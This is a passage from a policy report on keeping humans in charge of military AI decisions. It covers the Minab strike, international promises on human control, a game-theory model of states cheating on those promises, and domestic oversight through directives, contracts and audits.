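In March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. There is still no public answer. According to The Decoder, people reviewed the building several times over the years without updating the database. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip this check on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

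Nobody from Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site, partly because of staff cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. Common Dreams' *'An Abomination'* cites an Associated Press report that the cuts also stopped one office's work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not strike. The Los Angeles Times says a review might not have raised questions about the site.

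In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first led Project Maven, the Pentagon AI programme, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. A commander who approves a strike has to take reasonable steps to confirm what the target is, whether or not the software worked as designed, and cannot transfer that duty to Palantir by contract.

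#### After the strike

Palantir has since given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. This is a sensible use of AI, and roughly what Albergotti's sources said the technology could do. But nobody has published how many errors it misses. The function also gives officers more reason to expect Maven to catch old data, while Palantir maintains that catching it is not the company's responsibility. Unless the Pentagon names someone responsible for this check, the next failure could create a responsibility gap that did not exist when everyone knew that checking was their own job.

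The military has been slow to learn from the strike. Analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence in detail after a notable strike, but as of early July nobody had ordered such a review, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Its sources said that Central Command had shared the findings of a separate investigation with only a handful of officers, so commanders still planning strikes on Iran could not use them to avoid the same mistakes. A US official disagreed, saying that the investigation was meant to replace the usual review and took longer because the failures went back years. Erskine and Davis feared that opaque software would make it harder for states to learn from their wars, but in this case, by the sources' account, people were withholding evidence that investigators had already collected.

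### The decision to attack Iran

There is no good public evidence that AI informed the decision to go to war in February 2026. The reporting on Maven and Claude concerns how the military chose and prepared targets, and the ship incident happened after the war had begun. American agencies use AI widely, so it may have contributed to intelligence that the president or his advisers read, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did without the documents.

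Middle East Monitor's *The AI mirage* (2025), an opinion article, makes a stronger claim about the American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. It argues that a Palantir program called Mosaic led to them. According to the article, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, used Mosaic to search hundreds of millions of items such as social media posts, and between 6 and 12 June its output indicated a surge in Iran's enriched uranium. This finding then supposedly entered IAEA reports and, through them, the case for war.

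The article cites no document showing that events followed this route, and the dates make it less likely. On 31 May, before the supposed alert, the IAEA had already reported that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. The agency's inspectors establish such figures by measuring and sampling the material. The article also says that Trump relied on intelligence from outside sources. Software may have helped the IAEA decide where to look, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it caused a war.

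### Earlier tools for predicting attacks

Governments were using computers to predict attacks long before today's language models. In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began running a model intended to warn the leadership if the Soviet Union became weak enough for the United States to consider attacking first. A US presidential advisory board described it in a secret review in 1990. The model used about 40,000 weighted items of economic, political and military data to score Soviet power relative to American power, which was fixed at 100. The people who ran it considered a score of 60 safe, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

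The United States was not preparing a first strike. The score measured Soviet weakness, and the prediction of war came from an assumption that weakness would invite attack. KGB officers abroad also had orders to report signs of war preparations, such as lights on late in government offices, and some reported them without believing they meant anything. Like the chatbot that picked examples to fit a person's guess, the search could make an existing fear look better supported than it was. Soviet leaders were badly frightened but did not attack.

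Raven Sentry, a system that US special forces tried in Afghanistan, had the more modest task of identifying conditions in which insurgents tended to attack towns, such as mild, dry nights with little moonlight. Weather does not predict wars between states in this way.

### What nobody has counted

Ynet, Schuler, Hindustan Times and others all repeat CNN's report about the Chinese ship, so their articles add no independent evidence. CNN spoke to four people, but they may have learned what happened from the same briefing. The evidence on Minab is broader because CNN and Bloomberg each interviewed officials. Those officials could have reasons to blame the software, the staff cuts or their superiors, and Palantir has an obvious reason to blame the data.

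The errors that reach the press are also unrepresentative. Journalists hear about a mistake when it alarms enough people. They are unlikely to hear about a chatbot's error that a colleague corrects before the report goes out, and they cannot report one that nobody notices. Outsiders also don't learn how often AI correctly identified a suspicious shipment as harmless. One false alarm on this scale would be worrying if American analysts issued 1,000 AI-assisted reports that spring, but if they issued a million, analysts working without AI might have done worse. No published figures show which number is closer to the actual total.

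Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have called for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate the ship incident and the Minab strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that their letter relies on press reports and does not independently establish either failure. The senators also want to know whether AI-assisted targeting has had other serious failures that the public has not heard about. With full access, inspectors could read the analyst's prompts, see who approved the interception and find out whether anyone opened the school's file. To judge whether AI made these decisions worse, they would also have to count the mistakes it caught and the mistakes analysts made without it.

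## What states have promised each other, and whether the promises can be checked

Since 2022, governments have made several promises about human control of military AI. These promises are hard to check because they concern how a government reaches a decision, while other governments mostly see what it does afterwards. An American inspector general could demand to see the prompts behind the false report about the Chinese ship, but China could not. The ship's crew might have seen the aircraft and the boarding party, but they could not have known that the operation had started with a chatbot's mistake.

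### Six promises

None of the promises in the table is legally binding. Erskine and Miller quote or describe those made from 2022 to 2024. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports on the document from a summit in A Coruña, Spain. The account of the understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping comes from a television interview with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

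| Promise | Who made it | Main words or content | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear paper, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "maintain human control" of nuclear decisions | Using nuclear weapons |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 51 countries by that November | "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to keep military AI lawful | Mainly weapons and the conduct of war |
| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | 61 states, including the United States but not China | Human control of actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Using nuclear weapons |
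| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | United States, China | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Using nuclear weapons |
| A Coruña document, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states present, without the United States or China | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons; clear chains of command | Mainly weapons |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | United States, China | "No major military operation" without a human involved | Any major operation, including the start of a war |

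The United States, Britain and France wrote their paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Their pledge covers only nuclear weapons, so a government could start a conventional war entirely on a machine's advice without breaking it.

The US-led Political Declaration, which followed a summit in The Hague on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM), contains no commitment on the decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller read it as covering only weapons, because it discusses military AI in terms of weapons systems and specifies international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. That reading is slightly too narrow, since under the declaration, senior officials should also oversee other high-consequence uses of military AI, which could include a tool that forecasts attacks. The United States included the nuclear pledge in a version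 it published in February 2023, but the version other countries joined in November left it out.

The Blueprint from the next REAIM summit, in Seoul, came closer to addressing decisions about going to war. It recognises that AI could change intelligence work and command as well as weapons. Its list of risks includes miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, and it refers to the UN Charter, the main source of law on whether a state may use force. However, the 61 states that endorsed it made a specific commitment to human control only for nuclear weapons.

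Two months before Biden left office, he and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called this an important point of agreement but noted signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Such integration is compatible with the agreement, which restricts only who makes the final decision.

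At A Coruña, the number of states endorsing the document fell from 61 to 35. Its 20 principles include risk assessments, robust testing and training for the people who operate military AI. Canada, Germany, South Korea, Ukraine and two nuclear powers, Britain and France, endorsed it. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Others hesitated because they did not know how relations between the United States and Europe would develop, so the fall does not prove that governments avoid detailed commitments. One principle encourages states to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security". This is the closest any of the six promises comes to verification, but the exception would let a government share nothing.

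The understanding between Trump and Xi is the only one of the six that clearly covers starting a conventional war, but it is also the least well documented. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that AI must always remain under human control but does not mention military decisions.

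Bessent's wording is also loose. Bessent said in an interview that humans should be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which taken literally means that the machine decides and a person takes part. A phrase from an interview may mean little, but there is no official text to correct it. Nobody has defined "major" or "involved" either. The attempt to intercept the Chinese ship would have easily met this standard, because officers were in charge throughout.

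### Launching a weapon and informing the decision

The nuclear promises differ in scope. Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who read an AI-written warning, chose from AI-written options and gave the order would keep that promise. The Seoul Blueprint extends human "control and involvement" to all actions critical to informing the decision, which should include at least some of the work of producing the warning.

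In the invented record for the tool that assesses the missile launchers in stages, nobody reviewed the extraction stage, which turned a translated radio message into a claim about where the launchers were going. If a nuclear decision depended on that claim, leaving the stage unreviewed would break the wide promise but not the narrow one.

The wide promise still lets governments decide for themselves which actions are critical. Missile-warning computers have processed sensor signals automatically for decades, so "involvement" cannot mean that a person carries out every step. The Blueprint does not specify how much less would be enough, and a general who glances at a summary is involved in some sense.

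The Pentagon's 2024 nuclear planning guidance, which Erskine and Miller quote, keeps a human in the loop for actions critical to decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The addition of "terminate" is useful because software that wrongly reported continuing attacks could prolong a war as easily as a false alarm could start one.

A government can involve people in every critical action only if it can identify those actions. It can do so with a tool built in stages, but not with one general-purpose model that goes from raw intercepts to a recommended strike in a single reply. The wide wording is therefore a good argument for modular tools, although none of the six promises requires modular tools or a provenance record. The Political Declaration comes closest by calling for methods and documentation that defence staff can audit, but a ministry could comply by thoroughly documenting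 a single opaque model.

None of the six covers diplomatic decisions, so a government could let software choose the deadline in an ultimatum, recommend recognising a breakaway region or reject a ceasefire offer. Most of the nuclear wording covers the use of the weapons but not threats to use them. The UN Charter's ban on threatening force applies whoever or whatever drafts the threat, but it does not require a person to consider the threat first.

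### Why nuclear weapons came first

Erskine and Miller attribute the agreement on nuclear weapons partly to fear, since governments have known from the start of the nuclear age that these weapons could destroy whole societies.

Several things have kept other decisions about war off the agenda. Software that advises a cabinet does not look dangerous, because it is not part of the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Companies sell similar products to civilians. Governments discuss war in secret and guard their right to decide on it, so they are reluctant to let others regulate how they decide. Erskine and Miller also blame a failure of imagination, since AI advice on going to war still seemed speculative. That explanation has weakened since the CIA produced an intelligence report without a human author and a chatbot's error sent American aircraft towards a Chinese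 ship.

Governments that promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons probably do so as much because the promise is easy to keep as because they fear the consequences. They give up something they did not want, and the promise covers a rare act by very few people. In the United States, only the president can give the order. A similar promise about conventional war would affect thousands of analysts who already use AI every day, and their managers would have to decide which tasks it covered.

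States agreed much less about nuclear weapons when the wording moved from the decision to use them to the systems behind that decision. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding that, until all nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

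The United States, Britain and France voted against it, three years after promising human control themselves. Russia, North Korea and Israel also voted against it, so six of the nine states with nuclear weapons opposed the text. (Israel has never confirmed that it has any.) The other three, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it. The opponents may have objected because the text ties human control to the abolition of nuclear weapons and covers whole systems, including communications equipment that may run automatically. They may still want humans to decide whether to launch missiles, but their votes suggest that the consensus Erskine and Miller describe is mostly about that final decision.

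### The United Nations and the choice of forum

UN work on military AI long concentrated on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to gather views on military AI with a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". Decision-support tools for leaders fit that description, and an earlier draft of the resolution mentioned the risk of lowering the threshold for conflict. In committee, 165 states voted for that draft, Russia and North Korea voted against it, and six states abstained (the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*).

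The Secretary-General's report followed in June 2025. It summarised submissions from governments, companies and other groups and listed proposed rules. It created no obligations, but it gave diplomats a reason to discuss military uses of AI other than weapons. Later that year the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on the report. This time the United States, Israel and Burundi joined Russia and North Korea in voting no.

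UN discussions on rules for military AI had gained a new forum by July 2026, when Vestner and Cleobury published *AI in the Military Domain*. In October the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced another forum, open to companies and researchers as well as governments. All five major nuclear powers have helped to fund the institute's centre on AI and security, according to Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*. UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, said AI was entering early warning, intelligence and other areas one at a time, which made it "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

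UNIDIR plans voluntary guidelines for companies that build military AI. It also wants a shared dictionary, because governments use words such as "autonomy" in very different ways (WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026)). Without one, two governments could both promise "meaningful human control" while one means a cabinet debate and the other means an officer pressing a button.

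The rules of each forum limit what states can achieve there. A majority in the General Assembly can pass a resolution over the objections of the great powers, but the resolution does not bind them. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could agree on binding limits, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can prevent agreement. In November 2026 they extended their talks on autonomous weapons to 2028 without committing to binding rules. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

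The NPT, the forum for the 2022 pledge, also produced no new agreement. Its 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus (*U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026)).

### The United States, China and Russia in late 2026

The United States has moved away from multilateral promises and towards a private arrangement with China. In February 2026 it was one of two countries that voted against a UN scientific panel on AI, which 117 countries supported. An American diplomat told the assembly that governing AI was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (WTOP News' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026)). In October the United States argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military AI, while the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control.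 PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that supporters of regulation will meet again at a REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA) but has been willing to negotiate with Xi. In September 2026 their governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). In the official summaries quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to "SI incidents" and China's State Council to "AI incidents", and neither passage defines an incident.

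In November Bessent said that the two countries were still establishing the channel, and that the dialogue should let them exchange ways of keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes a public speech directly.

China supports a larger role for the UN. At the Security Council in September, it called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety, while the United States rejected global governance. But China has endorsed neither the Seoul document nor the A Coruña one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited the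 war with Iran.

Russia has joined none of the six promises in the table. It voted against the UN resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025 and against the one on nuclear command. In November 2026 a UN committee approved Russia's own resolution on AI, which calls for shared access to the technology and expressly excludes military use (CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026)). The vote was 79 to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's announcement, reports 47 abstentions, while CNews reports 42. Vladimir Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November, but Bessent attributed the promise on military operations only to Trump and Xi.

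Russia has the most nuclear warheads and has made none of these promises. The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have made their broadest promise only in conversation.

### What a rival could see

Arms control usually deals with objects. Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could visit a missile base and count the warheads on a chosen missile. Inspectors would have much less to count when checking a promise about decisions. The table lists what another state could learn about human control and what it would still not know.

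| Evidence | What a rival could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | Which decisions officially need a person's approval | Whether leaders follow it in a crisis |
| Exercises | Whether units wait for orders, and for how long | Whether they would behave the same way unobserved |
| Staffing | Whether analysts, linguists and watch officers still have jobs | Whether they check the software's output |
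| Procedures | Who must sign, and at what stage | Whether the person signing read anything |
| Hotline calls | Whether someone with authority answers | Whether that person is telling the truth |
| Software and prompts | Very little | The model, its version, its instructions and its data |
| Leaders' deliberations | The reasons they give in public | How much the machine's advice influenced them |

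Some of this evidence, such as response time, can show that a state broke its promise but not that it kept it. If a state answers a cyber attack within half a second, no person approved the response. If it waits two hours, a person may have considered the response, or the software may have been programmed to wait. Timing is not evidence either way for an invasion planned over several weeks.

Staffing offers some evidence of whether people are in a position to question a military's targets. The Pentagon's cuts to its civilian harm teams became public, so Iran or China could learn that it had lost some of the people who might have questioned a target. Outsiders know far less about the equivalent offices in China and Russia. When checking a promise depends on press reports and leaks, it is easier in a country where journalists can publish them, and American officials could reasonably complain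 that this puts more scrutiny on the United States.

Inspecting the software would be difficult even if both sides were willing. Inspectors would learn the weak points of a rival's tool and could later use them to deceive it. They also could not be sure that the version they tested would be the one used in a crisis, because staff can replace a model or rewrite its instructions in minutes, and Touchent's simulation showed that adding a single sentence can matter a lot.

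A state could prove a little without revealing its secrets. A cryptographic fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. A government could give a neutral body the fingerprint of each provenance record when the record was made. If a rival later accused the government of letting software start a war, it could release the records and show that nobody had rewritten them. But it could not prove that the records were complete, or that leaders had not consulted another tool on a private phone.

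The case of the Chinese ship shows that little of this evidence might be available in practice, because the force China could have observed would have looked the same if the intelligence had been excellent.

### The temptation to cheat

At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits on military AI but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking an agreement whatever the other side does, but both are better off if both keep it than if both break it.

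Suppose two rivals have promised to keep human checks that slow their decisions. These invented scores show how well one of them does in a year:

| | Rival keeps the checks | Rival drops the checks |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps the checks | 3 | 0 |
| State drops the checks | 4 | 1 |

If the rival keeps its checks, the state scores 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If the rival drops its checks, the state scores 1 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping them. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop their checks and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had kept them.

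Rivals face this choice repeatedly, however, and that can support a promise. Let *q* be the chance each year that a secret breach comes to light, after which both sides drop the checks for good and score 1 a year. Let *d* be the weight a state gives to next year compared with this year. Keeping the promise is then worth 3 ÷ (1 − *d*) in total. The value of cheating, *V*, is 4 this year plus whatever follows from being caught or not:

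*V* = 4 + *d*[*q* ÷ (1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)*V*]

Cheating stops paying when *V* is no greater than the value of keeping the promise, which requires

*q* ≥ (1 − *d*) ÷ 2*d*

A patient state with *d* = 0.9 would keep its promise if the chance of discovery were only about 6 percent a year. With *d* = 0.5, the chance would have to be 50 percent. If *d* were below one-third, even certain discovery would not be enough.

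Patchy evidence from exercises, staffing and leaks might support a promise in peacetime, but it would be nearly useless during a crisis, because leaders who expect an imminent attack care very little about their long-term reputation.

The scores are also right only if dropping the checks is an advantage, and it may not be, because a state that drops them is more likely to act on a false alarm and start a war it did not want. If that danger lowers the 4 in the table to a 2, the best response to a rival that keeps its checks is to keep them too. The two states would then no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would only need enough confidence that the other was keeping its checks, which is much easier to provide than proof.

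The realistic scores depend on the decision. Seconds can matter in cyber defence and minutes in missile warning, so governments are tempted to drop checks there. A government considering an invasion loses little by spending a day tracing its sources. The decision to start a conventional war is therefore relatively well suited to a promise, though most existing promises leave it out. But governments act on the scores they believe in, and a military convinced that whoever decides faster will win will treat every check as a disadvantage.

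### What a promise can do without inspectors

Some promises made without inspections have failed, and others have largely worked. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a binding treaty with no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it. In 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, yet both countries withdrew thousands of weapons, although outsiders could never confirm that Russia withdrew all it had promised to. Both governments wanted to be rid of weapons that were expensive to guard and easy to lose. Whether the governments wanted to keep their promises seems to have mattered more than whether the promises were legally binding.

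A promise to keep people in charge of decisions about war could work where leaders already want to keep that power for themselves. It gives officials wording to cite when a contractor proposes to remove a check, and it lets a rival ask awkward questions. The promise can also mislead. A government that believes its rival's officers will think before responding to a warning shot may take risks it would avoid if it knew that software would respond.

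Two experts in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese specialists have proposed more specific commitments. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyber attacks on the other country's nuclear command or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, as well as a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has endorsed the proposals. One advantage of banning attacks on named systems is that the victim would know if someone broke the ban, though it might not know who did or whether a person had given the order.

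A hotline could help with that last uncertainty. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed a notification system that would let one side tell the other when an autonomous system had done something the other might mistake for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. It is meant to prevent two automated systems from responding to each other faster than people can intervene.

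As described, that system would not have covered the incident with the Chinese ship, because no autonomous system acted. A more useful rule would also cover operations that people order because of an AI error. The United States might not have wanted to use it, because once officials had stopped the operation, saying nothing was less embarrassing than admitting the error. If the boarding had already begun, a quick admission could have kept the two crews from shooting at each other.

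A hotline helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The recipient may also doubt a claim that a software fault caused an attack, because a government that attacked deliberately would say the same thing. It would have more reason to believe the claim if the two sides had already used the hotline for small incidents and found each other truthful.

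Governments may do better to check the facts that an AI tool reports than to check the tool itself. The *Yinhe* dispute ended when inspectors searched the ship's cargo, without examining American intelligence methods. A government that fears its neighbour's missile launchers during an exercise could send observers, whatever its software had concluded about the launchers.

The Vienna Document, a politically binding agreement, already requires European and North American states to announce large military exercises and to invite observers once 13,000 troops take part. Russia and Belarus reported 12,700 troops for their 2017 Zapad exercise, but several Western governments thought the real number was far higher. An observer at Zapad could have learned a good deal about what the troops were preparing for without inspecting any software code.

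## How a state can enforce human authority at home

People can find out much more about how their own government decides than foreign governments can. Western governments, for example, could only guess how many troops Russia had really sent to the Zapad military exercise. At home, auditors can read a tool's logs, legislators can question whoever signed a decision, and a ministry can refuse to buy software that keeps no logs. These checks protect human authority over war only if something prompts people to use them and officials who ignore them face consequences.

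### Laws and directives

The main American rule on human control of military AI is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. A military service needs approval from a group of senior officials before it develops most kinds of autonomous weapon, and again before troops can use the weapon. But the deputy defence secretary can waive this review for urgent military need, so the check is weakest when a war is about to start.

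A program that forecasts an invasion or ranks a president's options needs no such approval, because it is not a weapon. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not cover automated defences that strike back at an attacker's network. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate".

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon. Military Times reports that it calls for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning military work around what current AI can do. Hegseth also ordered that every contract for AI services permit "any lawful use", so a supplier that insists on its own limits can lose the business. Such contracts leave the limits to the law, and no American statute specifically limits how a president may use AI advice when deciding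 whether to start a war.

A department can also rewrite its own directive. On 5 June President Trump told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and gave it 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, according to the Small Wars Journal. The deadline passed in early September, and it is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon has finished the new version.

A statute is harder to change. Five days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence authorisation act that would write the directive's review process into law. People would have to be able to intervene in or stop the systems, which would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures and near misses, which might include incidents like the false report about the Chinese ship. None of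 the provisions Liang describes specifically covers tools that advise a president on going to war. The House version mostly tells the Pentagon to update the directive. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, says the House bill failed to strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons.

Congress declared in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not weaken the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear orders, but this statement of policy carries no penalty. The Senate draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban using AI to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgement. The draft does not include a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which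 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately. Like the promise Biden and Xi made, both the existing policy and the proposed ban would let a president order a launch because of an AI-written warning.

The draft may not become law. Negotiators were still working on a final text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections and will take over in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identifies disputes over the size of the defence budget and over Iran as the likely main obstacles.

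Japan has a stronger legal check on the decision to use force. Its defence ministry's first basic policy on AI, from July 2024, treats AI as an aid to human judgement and calls for human involvement, but it barely covers ministers' decisions on whether to use force. An older law fills part of that gap. Before ordering the armed forces to defend the country, the prime minister needs parliament's approval for a plan. The plan must state the facts behind the government's belief that Japan faces an attack. In an emergency the prime minister can seek approval afterwards, but must withdraw the forces if parliament refuses.

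Members of Japan's parliament could therefore ask where each of those facts came from and whether software produced it. Japan has never ordered such a mobilisation, so nobody knows how hard they would press for answers. The law also does not entitle them to see the tool or its logs.

### Buying and testing the tool

A ministry can set conditions before it buys software, while it can still buy from someone else. In Erskine's report, Deeks recommends contracts that let the defence department see a supplier's data sets, training processes and the limitations of its systems. A contract for the tool that assesses the missile launchers might include these terms:

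| Contract term | What the government could do | Sanction if the supplier breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Separable stages | Test, replace or switch off the forecast without losing the translations | Reject the delivery |
| Complete logs | Trace each claim to a source, model version and reviewer | Withhold payment until the logs work |
| Right to audit | Send its own testers at any time, with access to past results | End the contract |
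| No silent updates | Keep the tested version until it has checked the new one | Return to the old version at the supplier's expense |
| Disclosure of known faults | Learn where the model fails before relying on it | Recover damages |

A fairly small audit can be useful. Suppose a reviewer has approved 2 percent of the log entries without reading the material. If auditors pick 150 entries at random and can recognise the ones approved this way, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. They would need more time to find out whether those entries had affected a decision.

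The Pentagon already imposes some of these terms when teams use AI to write software. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires the teams to record the models, versions and important data sets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. For some of this work, the AI service must also let designated officials audit and monitor its use. These rules would not cover an analyst's question to a chatbot about a ship's cargo, because the analyst is not writing software.

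ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* describes a more relevant duty for the intelligence agencies. Under Section 6602 of a defence act, their chief information officer must identify AI systems that several agencies could share. The section also provides for documenting what AI systems can and cannot do, where their data came from and how they perform in continuing tests. This documentation would help a buyer compare tools, but it would not record how a particular briefing was produced.

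Governments often fail to buy the rights they later need. The United States did not secure all the technical data for its F-35 fighter, so it has depended on the manufacturers for maintenance. The September instruction is meant to prevent this by requiring contracts to include enough intellectual property and data rights to run, maintain and modify the software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. But it also makes flexible agreements, which are exempt from many procurement rules, one of the default ways to buy software. Officials would have to negotiate the right to audit a decision tool each time, and they might leave it out under pressure to buy quickly.

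Even good contract terms need someone to enforce them. Under the Senate draft, the Pentagon's operational testing office would check that autonomous and AI systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

### Oversight that works in a crisis

In Erskine's report, Sienknecht proposes an AI oversight body to advise the people deciding whether to use force. It would sit within the military and have strong links to politicians, lawyers and industry. Its members would include developers, integrators, decision-makers and experts in law, ethics, technology and civil society. The body would also help assign duties under proxy responsibility.

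Such a body would be well informed but not very independent. Developers would help judge tools that they or their competitors had built, and decision-makers would sit on a body meant to restrain them. Because it would only advise, ministers could ignore it without penalty. It would be more useful if it could refuse to approve a tool for cabinet use and require any minister who overruled it to record the reason. Assaad and Williams suggest an independent regulator, with the nuclear industry as one model. A nuclear regulator can shut down a reactor, but few governments would let an outside official shut down their intelligence systems during a crisis.

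Osonde Osoba, another contributor, argues for a smaller programme. Osoba says that even rules for responsible AI with little detail could encourage a culture of accountability, and that technical explanations of opaque models will not solve the accountability problem. A minimal version might require every tool to have a named owner, a list of approved uses, a record of failures and a regular exercise in which a team tries to mislead the tool. The owner could withdraw a tool that failed.

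Osoba also describes how inefficient rules could weaken deterrence by slowing a state's decisions. Suppose a rival could seize a disputed island in 36 hours. A government that takes 24 hours to decide and 10 to move its forces can respond in 34 hours, which is in time. If a review of the AI analysis adds eight hours, the response comes six hours too late, and a rival who knows this has more reason to attack.

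The government could avoid most of that delay by reviewing the tool before any crisis. During the crisis, reviewers would only have to confirm that staff were using the approved version for a purpose it had passed tests for, and find out whether a person had checked the analysis's main claim. If they had not finished within an hour, the analysis could go to the cabinet with a notice that the review was incomplete, so ministers could decide without waiting for it.

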